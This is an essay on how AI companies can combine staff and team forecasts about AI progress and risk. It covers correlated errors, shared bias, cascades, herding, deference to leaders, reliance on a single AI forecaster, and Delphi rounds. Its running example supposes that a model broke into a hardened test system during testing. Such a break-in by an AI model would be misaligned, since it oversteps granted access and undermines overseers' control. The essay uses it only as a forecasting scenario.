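The identity gives the benefit of averaging on one question. Over many questions, the benefit depends on how closely the teams' errors are related. Call a team's error the gap between its forecast and the real chance of the event. Suppose that each team's errors average out to zero and have a variance of σ², and that the errors of any two teams have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of

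σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

The error variance of an average of *n* forecasts is the sum of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by *n*². If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five teams' forecasts cuts the variance by four fifths. If they are positively correlated, part of the variance remains however many teams the company adds. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes this part as a "constant price" for correlation.

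The average of *n* correlated forecasts is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Five teams are worth | A hundred teams are worth | The most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If the correlation between any two teams' errors were 0.5, a company with five teams would gain almost nothing from a sixth. Reducing the correlation among the five to 0.2 would help more than adding 95 teams.

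AI forecasters are convenient for testing this because researchers can ask several models the same hundred questions. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used five models and 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. They averaged five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and tried all 101 possible combinations. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

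Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. Without it, the best combination scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, which probably inflates the best combination's score, and they regard the ranking as more reliable than the exact numbers. Even so, a company that ranked its teams by individual accuracy and dropped the third-best could lose the one that contributed most to the average.

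But variety among forecasters does not make up for a lack of skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. A company may therefore do better to leave out weak forecasters or give them less weight.

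*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models. If every team in a lab used the same in-house model to help with its forecasts, the teams' errors would probably become more correlated too.

### Forecast first, then merge

Teams that forecast separately keep whatever independence they have, and the lab can then combine their numbers with a formula. If the teams merge their views before anyone writes down a forecast, they lose some of that independence, which a formula can't restore afterward.

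Suppose that the five teams' errors are independent, but the other four teams see the security team's 70% before they report, and each moves halfway towards it. The policy team now reports 37.5%, the training team 45%, the safety team 47.5% and the evaluation team 50%. The average rises from 30% to 50%, although the four teams have learned only the security team's number. The average now in effect gives the security team's original forecast a weight of 60% and each of the others 10%, so it is worth 2.5 independent forecasters instead of five. The variance of the forecasts also falls from 0.047 to 0.012, so the teams appear to agree much more than they did before.

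*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts before they report to a decision-maker. The decision-maker needs to know both the forecasts and who saw whose. In a company, people may pick up their colleagues' opinions over lunch, and nobody will have a record of that.

The other teams might still be right to move towards the security team's forecast if, for example, that team has watched the model break into a test system. Sharing evidence can make each forecast better while making the errors more alike, so whether it improves the average depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a meeting raises the correlation among the five teams' errors from 0.2 to 0.8. If the individual forecasts got no better, the error variance of their average would rise from 0.36σ² to 0.84σ². The meeting would have to reduce the variance of each team's errors by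 about 57% to offset this increase.

A meeting could achieve that if one team had decisive evidence, but probably not if the teams only compared opinions. The company can test this by collecting separate forecasts, holding the meeting, collecting revised forecasts and later checking which set was more accurate.

### Errors that everyone makes in the same direction

So far the errors have averaged out to zero over many questions. If every team also errs by the same amount *b* in the same direction, the expected squared gap between the average forecast and the real chance is

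*b*² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

The first term is the shared bias, which does not depend on *n*. For example, with a bias of 15 percentage points, a σ of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5, one team has an expected squared gap of 0.063. Averaging five teams reduces this to 0.047, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it only to 0.043.

Forecasts of AI progress show that such biases can be large. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

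Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. An average of two numbers always lies between them, so no weighting of the two groups' forecasts could have given more than 8.6%.

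Across the tournament as a whole, the median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology in general. A company could not have corrected its AI forecasts by studying its forecasters' errors about climate technology. Accuracy on these short-term questions also did not correlate with any particular view of long-term catastrophic risks, so it gives little guidance on whose estimates of those risks to trust.

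Todd scored more recent forecasts and found that the same pattern has continued since 2022. He had predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he joined the institute's expert panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

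Other members of the panel expected less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast among its 339 experts was 75% on the same test by 2030. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He also describes a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a comparable achievement.

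Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would stay fast or return to the earlier trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was reasonable, but if many forecasters make the same compromise, they will all miss in the same direction. He also underestimated how quickly test scores can rise once models start to do well. A jump from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

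More recent panel forecasts may also be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

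The same panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Nobody can score those dates yet. The forecasters' past underestimates of AI test scores are a reason to suspect the dates are too late, but the forecasters could still be right that AI will take decades to match professionals in every occupation.

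### Whether insiders erred differently

Although some forecasts have underestimated AI progress, *2025 in AI predictions* graded a collection of public predictions about 2025 and found that they mostly overestimated it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the grader judged false in the relevant sense. Another person expected a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but the best model got about 37%.

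The grader acknowledged a selection effect in which people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions about it. Todd scored panels and surveys, whose members had to answer even if they expected nothing dramatic. The two results are therefore compatible, and a company's forecast could be too early or too late depending on whom it asked.

Even a very aggressive forecast can overestimate some things and underestimate others. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, predicted faster progress than most forecasters did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026,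 when by Todd's count Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Company leaders erred differently from outsiders, since their dates tended to be slightly too early. It is less clear that their staff did. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy professionals and industry workers. Their panel included key technical staff at frontier AI companies, but the industry group was not limited to them. Buck and Anders recall that ChatGPT surprised even the people who worked on it, which also suggests that inside information does not remove shared bias.

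If insiders tend to predict developments too early and outsiders too late, averaging their forecasts will cancel some of the error, but the average won't necessarily be more accurate than the better group's forecast. Suppose a company's leaders expect a development in six months, an outside panel expects it in 30, and it takes 12. The average of 18 months is six months too late, which is as far off as the leaders' forecast. A company would need a record of both groups' past forecasts to know how much weight to give each.

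### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Staff at AI companies have the most direct evidence about how much AI speeds up their work, but they may all misjudge the speedup in the same way. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 software developers were too optimistic about how AI affected their task times, by 40 percentage points on average. Asking more developers in that trial would have given a more precise estimate of what developers believed, but not of how much AI helped them.

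METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported completing tasks three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only between 1.4 and 2 times. As in the dispute over the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview, part of the difference may be work people do only because AI makes it easy, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

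The choice of question can bias most answers in the same direction. If a company wants to know how much more its researchers contribute but asks how much faster they finish tasks, most answers are likely to be too high. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may have overestimated their gains for this reason. It describes the survey behind the fourfold figure as a 130-person Slack poll. Polling 1,300 people with the same misunderstanding would not have reduced the bias.

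Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. But the survey is weak evidence about lab employees in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many participants came from its staff's professional networks.

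METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates because of it, which would have made those estimates more accurate. They may instead have lowered their estimates too far, or their work may have benefited less from AI.

METR recommends that AI companies define the gain more carefully and ask managers or productivity researchers to estimate it, instead of asking staff about themselves. A company has fewer such people, so their average would be noisier. It could still be more accurate if their shared bias is smaller, though managers who pushed for more AI spending might have their own bias.

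## How forecasters come to copy one another

Forecasters may share an error because they rely on the same faulty evidence or because they copy one another. Some copying is sensible, since a colleague's forecast is a clue to what the colleague knows. Herding means moving one's stated forecast toward other people's for reasons other than the evidence behind their forecasts, such as fear of looking foolish. Both kinds of copying make a group's errors more alike and can produce a consensus that reflects far less information than the group's members have.

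### Information cascades

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. At the start, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better than B. Each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person can infer that the first person's tip favoured A. That cancels out her own tip, so she goes by the starting odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

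Everyone in this example is rational, and nobody wants to fit in. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the others by ignoring her tip a "herd externality". People who didn't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices, so their own choices stop revealing what they know. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often this leads people to the wrong answer. Their model can apply to teams that forecast in turn whether an AI model will cross a threshold. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first, and each team has private evidence that points to the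 right answer two times in three. Each team hears the earlier teams' answers but not their evidence. If a team finds the two answers equally likely, it tosses a coin.

The first team follows its evidence. If the second team's evidence points the other way, the two cancel out and the second team tosses a coin. If the first two teams give the same answer, the third should agree with them even if its own evidence points the other way, and so should every later team. If the first two give different answers, the third is in the same position as the first and follows its own evidence.

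Both teams have correct evidence 4/9 of the time and misleading evidence 1/9 of the time. In the other 4/9 of cases their evidence conflicts, and the coin makes them disagree in half of those cases. When it makes them agree, they are equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Answers of the first two teams | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 |
| Both wrong | 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9 |
| One right, one wrong | 2/9 |

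After a disagreement, the next two teams face the same odds, so in the long run the cascade is wrong with probability 2/(5 + 2) = 2/7, or 29%. A single team would be wrong 33% of the time, so the later teams add very little. A majority vote among eleven teams that answered privately would be wrong only 12% of the time. Even with three such teams, the majority would be wrong 26% of the time, slightly less often than the cascade.

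Better evidence makes cascades more accurate, but it improves private votes much more. If each team's evidence were right 80% of the time, a cascade would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with about 1% for a majority of eleven private votes. Cascades also start quickly. After ten teams have answered, the chance that no cascade has begun is less than 0.1%.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information. A chief executive who hears ten teams agree may therefore have the evidence of only two, and might be surprised if one new public test result changes all ten answers at once.

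If later teams can see the earlier teams' evidence as well as their answers, the evidence accumulates, and enough contrary evidence will eventually change everyone's answer. A lab that wants its teams to learn from each other would do better to share test results and security logs than a list of who thinks the model is dangerous.

### Why percentages help, and why order still matters

Asking for percentages also makes a complete cascade less likely. In the example above, a first team with evidence that the model will cross the threshold would state 67%. A second team with conflicting evidence would state 50% instead of tossing a coin, and the third team could work out what both had seen. Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, note that complete cascades are rare in forecasts of company earnings, which can take many values. A company loses some of this advantage if it offers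 staff only a few broad options, as Anthropic did when its Opus 4.6 survey grouped every probability below 50% into one option.

The order of the forecasts can still distort their average. In Da and Huang's simple model, each forecaster combines private information with the average of the earlier forecasts. Information from the first forecasters gets more weight because it influences every later forecast.

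The five teams in the running example would privately forecast 5%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 70%. Suppose they report one after another, and each states the average of its own private forecast and those of the teams before it.

| Order of reporting | Stated forecasts | Average of the stated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Security, policy, training, safety, evaluation | 70%, 37.5%, 31.7%, 30%, 30% | 39.8% |
| Policy, training, safety, evaluation, security | 5%, 12.5%, 16.7%, 20%, 30% | 16.8% |

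The company's forecast would be 40% or 17% from the same evidence, depending on which team spoke first. If the teams had reported privately, the average would have been 30% in either order. When the teams speak in turn, the first team's private forecast gets 46% of the weight and the last team's gets 4%.

The last team's stated forecast is 30% in both orders, so the company could use that one and ignore the others. This works only if every team correctly infers what the earlier teams thought before hearing from anyone else. In a real company, the evaluation team may hear the same opinion from three colleagues without realizing that all three got it from the security team.

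### Being wrong alone

Forecasters may also copy a view they privately doubt. According to Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, managers who worry about their reputations may imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This herding can be rational for the managers but inefficient for everyone else. Scharfstein and Stein also apply their model to decisions within firms.

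In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains that agreeing with other managers is a sign of ability, because able managers all see a piece of the same truth while less able managers see unrelated noise. If an investment fails, a manager looks better if others made it too, because they can "share the blame".

A small example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled. The skilled ones all see the same evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three, and the rest guess. An executive hears yes-or-no forecasts from two people, assumes that each reports their own view, and later learns what happened. The table gives the probability that the executive should assign to the second forecaster being skilled.

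| | Gave the same answer as the first forecaster | Gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second forecaster was right | 63% | 44% |
| Second forecaster was wrong | 55% | 22% |

In this example, the second forecaster looks better after being wrong with a colleague than after being right alone, so agreeing is the better career move whatever happens.

Scharfstein and Stein's model is an extreme case, because its able forecasters always see exactly the same evidence. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, show that the model produces herding even without such a correlation, except in degenerate cases. In an AI company, a safety team that alone predicts an incident may lose credibility if the incident never happens, but it probably won't lose credibility for missing an incident that everyone else missed too.

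Other incentives encourage forecasters to stand out. Suppose five forecasters all think an event has a 30% chance of happening, and their company gives a prize for the closest forecast on each question. If they all state 30%, each has a one-in-five chance of winning the tie-break. A forecaster who states 20% while the others state 30% will win outright if the event doesn't happen, which all five think is 70% likely.

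Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, encourages bold forecasts. It awards points for beating the Wall Street consensus and deducts them for doing worse, on an exponential scale meant to draw out private information. That may counteract herding, but it also gives people a reason to state a more extreme number than they believe. A company could instead score each person's squared error over many questions, without ranking them, since this rewards honest forecasts.

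### What happens when people see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested copying without any career pressure. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times and was paid for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, depending on the question, students saw the group's average answer, all 12 answers or none of the others' answers.

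When students saw other answers, their estimates became much more similar, but the group's accuracy did not improve significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer had to include about one more estimate on each side to capture the truth than in groups that saw no other answers. The students nevertheless became more confident. A company that relied on their agreement or confidence would have become more certain without good reason.

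But the students must have become more accurate on average, because the diversity identity implies that if the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a later analysis of the same data that confirmed this.

Becker also reports an experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. They estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Most worked in networks of 40 and revised their estimates twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In centralized networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. A control group of 320 people could revise their answers without seeing anyone else's.

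Copying made the decentralized groups more accurate. The spread of their estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%, while the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. In the control group, individual errors fell by only 3% and the group's accuracy did not significantly change, so second and third tries do not explain the improvement. The better explanation is that people whose first estimates were accurate revised them less, which gave them more influence over the final average.

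In the centralized networks, the spread fell by about as much, but accuracy did not reliably improve. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. The participants did not know that one person was more connected than the others, so they were not deferring to a leader.

Da and Huang studied company earnings forecasts on Estimize, a site that recorded whether users had looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. About a third of the users in their sample were financial analysts, and the rest were students and professionals from other industries. Across 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements, looking at others' forecasts made individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate, because users gave less weight to what they knew themselves.

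Users who look at other forecasts may differ from those who don't, perhaps because they know less about the company. Da and Huang therefore ran experiments with Estimize in 2015 in which they hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users. The consensus of these "blind" forecasts was significantly more accurate than the consensus of matched forecasts by users who could see the others. In a pilot with 13 stocks, users made a blind forecast and could then revise it after seeing the others. The average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised one for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

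This convinced Estimize to hide the consensus from each user until they had made a forecast. The published version of the study, *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020), concludes that publicly disclosing more information may not always improve a group's decisions.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect an improvement like the one the larger experiment found. Their groups' error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average answer, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, on which a few enormous guesses inflated the average while the typical guess was too low. For example, the average guess for the number of murders was 838, the median was 170 and the true number was 198. Students who moved toward the average therefore often moved in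 the right direction.

The tasks also differed. Becker's participants all looked at the same picture, so they had little private evidence for copying to hide, and copying could help by giving more influence to people who were good at estimating. Estimize users could know different things about a company, and they forecast one after another, which gave early users more influence. An AI company's teams are more like the Estimize users in both respects, unless the company has them forecast at the same time.

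The effect of social influence on a group's accuracy also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. When the first estimates were fairly symmetrical, groups did better if everyone had similar influence. When a few estimates were far higher than the rest, groups did better if some people had more influence than others. A few extremely high guesses can badly distort an average, but a randomly chosen influential person is unlikely to have made one of them.

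This difference could matter for AI forecasts, because predicted dates can be decades apart, while probabilities cannot go above 100%. If five teams expect a capability in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032 and 2150, their average is about 2054. If all the teams moved toward the forecast of one team chosen at random, the average would usually get closer to what most of them expect. But the company could also take the median, which is 2030, without any team copying another.

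### When the chief executive states a date first

Heads of AI companies have publicly predicted when very capable AI will arrive, and their staff almost inevitably hear these predictions. A staff survey taken afterward will partly measure how far people defer to the boss. If ten employees each move their own date halfway toward the chief executive's, the average of their answers gives the chief executive's date a weight of 50% and each employee's original date 5%, even if the chief executive does not take the survey.

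Becker's results suggest that staff moving their forecasts toward a leader's could make the average better or worse. Suppose the staff privately expect a capability in 24 months on average, and the chief executive says eight. If they move halfway toward the chief executive's forecast, their average falls to 16 months. If the capability takes 12 months, their error falls from 12 months to four. If it takes 30 months, their error grows from six months to 14. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts suggests that some deference to company leaders might have helped.

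Influential Estimize users had a similar effect. The final consensus tended to rise when they forecast higher earnings than the current consensus, and to fall when they forecast lower earnings. Da and Huang found that when a company's share price was falling, the final consensus was more accurate if the influential users were pessimistic early on, and less accurate if they were optimistic despite the fall. Influential people can therefore spread bad news quickly, but also unjustified optimism.

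A chief executive may know more than most of the staff, and their forecast may deserve a lot of weight. A company can still collect the staff's dates first and then decide how much weight to give the chief executive's. If staff have already moved their dates toward the chief executive's, nobody can tell by how much, so the company can't undo it. The chief executive also loses a chance to find out whether the staff really agree, and may become more confident after hearing their own date repeated back.

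Anonymity can reduce the pressure to conform, but it doesn't stop all copying. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed to a group's answers even when its members were anonymous, though the effect was significantly weaker than when they could see each other. Employees who answer an anonymous survey have less reason to fear disagreeing with their boss, but they may still think the boss knows best.

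### When every team asks the same AI model

Teams that never speak to each other can still end up with similar forecasts if they all consult the same AI model. Consulting one is becoming more tempting as AI forecasts improve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes systems that usually consist of a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added tools and instructions for researching a question. The post includes a forecast from one such system, made by FutureSearch, that cost $8, took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

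Astral Codex Ten judged the best AI systems and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart by mid-2026, with AI perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. An AI system came third in that spring's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and AI. If the trend continues, Astral Codex Ten expects AI to be well ahead of the best people by mid-2027. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what remains unpredictable is due to chance.

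A good AI forecast can improve every team's forecast and still make the company's average less accurate. Suppose five teams and an AI make forecasts with independent errors, each with variance σ², and each team then moves its forecast halfway toward the AI's. The error variance of each team's forecast falls from σ² to 0.5σ², but the error variance of the teams' average rises from 0.2σ² to 0.3σ² because all five forecasts now share the AI's error.

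| What the company uses | Error variance if the AI is as accurate as a team | Error variance if the AI's own variance is a quarter of a team's |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five private forecasts | 0.20σ² | 0.20σ² |
| Average after each team moves halfway to the AI forecast | 0.30σ² | 0.11σ² |
| Five private forecasts and one AI forecast, weighted by accuracy | 0.17σ² | 0.11σ² |

If the AI is much more accurate than the teams, teams that move their forecasts halfway toward the AI's lose almost no accuracy compared with the best possible weighting. But the company needs to know how accurate the AI is, and it can choose the weight itself only if it has the teams' private forecasts and the AI's forecast separately. It could treat the AI as a sixth team and ask the other five to write down their forecasts before consulting it.

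The calculation also assumes that the AI has no consistent bias. If its forecasts for some kind of question are typically 15 percentage points too low, five teams that move halfway toward them will all be pulled down by about 7.5 points, and averaging won't remove that error. This is a particular concern for forecasts of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten doubts that AI systems' success at predicting elections and wars tells us much about how well they predict unusual, long-term changes to society. It also notes that AI experts have predicted AI progress better than human superforecasters, so a system that matches superforecasters in general may not match a lab's own researchers on this subject.

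A second AI system may not be much of a check on the first. The author asked two systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. For a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, the two systems gave 1% and 2.2%. The author, who supports the effort to get such a treaty, did not accept these estimates and suspected that the question was too different from those AI forecasters have been shown to answer well. That suspicion may be right or may be wishful thinking, and the agreement between the two systems does little to settle it, since they could share the same blind spot.

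Language models could well share a blind spot, given the correlated errors mentioned earlier. A lab could test for this by giving several models the same hundred questions, whose answers the lab knows but the models have not seen. If two models usually miss in the same direction, the lab should count their agreement as little more than one forecast.

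## Feedback rounds: what Delphi convergence does to accuracy

In most of the experiments on copying, people saw each other's numbers but not the reasons behind them. In Delphi, experts also see the reasons, but not who gave them, so that they can learn from a colleague's evidence without deferring to the colleague's rank. Forecasts usually move closer together over the rounds, but this can happen without the group getting closer to the truth.

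### How the procedure works

Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. An AI company could use it to forecast whether its next model will cross a threshold:

1. Each team privately sends a facilitator its estimate and its reasons.
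2. The facilitator sends every team a summary of the estimates and reasons, without names.
3. Each team keeps or revises its estimate, again privately.
4. The facilitator repeats the summary and revision until a stopping rule ends the process.
5. The median of the last estimates becomes the group's forecast.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts answer four questionnaires. The facilitator asks those whose answers lie outside the middle half of the group to defend or reconsider them. The five teams in the running example forecast 5%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 70%, so the middle half runs from 20% to 30%. The facilitator would therefore ask the policy team to defend or reconsider its 5% and the security team its 70%.

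Questioning the teams with the highest and lowest forecasts is fairer than Anthropic's approach in its Opus 4.6 survey, which was to follow up only with staff who gave worrying answers. But teams in the middle still don't have to explain their forecasts. The safety team could have picked 25% with hardly any evidence, while a well-informed security team might lower its forecast to avoid another round of questions. A company could prevent this by asking every team for its reasons.

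The facilitator also has a lot of influence. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, notes that the facilitator has to pass on important information because the experts never meet. If the facilitator shortens "we watched the model break into a hardened test system" to "security concerns", the other teams have little reason to change their forecasts.

If a company keeps running feedback rounds until its teams agree, the rounds will end in either agreement or exhaustion, and neither is much evidence about the model. It would do better to fix the number of rounds in advance, or to stop when the teams have no new evidence to report.

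### The same convergence around a right or wrong answer

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that opinions in RAND's experiments usually converged strongly, with the spread shrinking each round. Convergence improves accuracy if better-informed people hold their position and others move toward them. Similarly, in Becker's decentralized networks, people with accurate first estimates revised them less.

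Suppose the security team has watched an early version of the model break into a test system. In one Delphi exercise, the team describes what it saw, and the other four teams move halfway toward its forecast. In another, secrecy rules stop the team from describing the test, and every team moves halfway toward the median.

| | First round | After the security team shares its evidence | After every team moves toward the median |
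|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5% | 37.5% | 15% |
| Training | 20% | 45% | 22.5% |
| Safety | 25% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Evaluation | 30% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Security | 70% | 70% | 47.5% |
| Median | 25% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 65 points | 32.5 points | 32.5 points |

The teams' disagreement halves whether or not the security team shares its evidence. But if the model crosses the threshold, the squared error of the median forecast is 0.28 when the security team shares its evidence and 0.56 when it doesn't. An executive who heard only that the disagreement had halved could not tell which had happened.

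The security team could also be wrong. If a fault in the test system made the break-in look much more impressive than it was, and the model doesn't cross, the median that moved toward the security team's forecast has a squared error of 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the median that stayed at 25%. Sharing vivid evidence helps only if the evidence is good, so other teams need enough detail to check it.

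When every team moved toward the median, the median did not change. This is true whenever an odd number of forecasters each move toward the median without passing it, even if some move much further than others. After four such revisions, the five teams would look almost unanimous, with forecasts between 23.75% and 27.8%, but no one would have learned anything about the model, and the company would have the same forecast it started with.

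An average can change if some teams move and others don't. If the security team stayed at 70% and the other four moved halfway toward the group's average of 30%, the new average would be 34%. The security team would gain influence by refusing to move, whether it knew more or was stubborn.

### Delphi against averages, meetings and markets

The main review of the evidence, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), favours Delphi. Delphi groups did better than simple averages of judgments from people who had not interacted in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

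These counts show which method won, but not by how much. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept, which makes it hard to generalize. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, left out two of the discussion-group studies because they had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced the score to three to one, with two ties.

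Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison of four methods, with 227 students in 11 groups per method. The groups answered ten factual questions by estimating a percentage, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts whose final value depended on the correct answer. In the "nominal groups", they made private estimates, talked, and then estimated privately again.

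| Method | How people shared what they knew | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous estimates and optional written comments | 5.6 points |
| Nominal group | Open discussion between private estimates | 5.9 points |
| Prediction market | Trades, without reasons | 7.1 points |
| Ordinary meeting | Open discussion to reach one answer | 7.2 points |

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, but Delphi was the only method that clearly improved on the average of its groups' first estimates. It was significantly more accurate than an ordinary meeting on two questions and significantly less accurate on none. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasting problems.

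The student experiment probably makes meetings look better than they would in an AI company. The students had no bosses in the room, and Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy. The students also had no special knowledge to share about the questions. In an AI company, the chief executive may be in the meeting and the security team may have logs that no one else has read, so a structured method could have a larger advantage.

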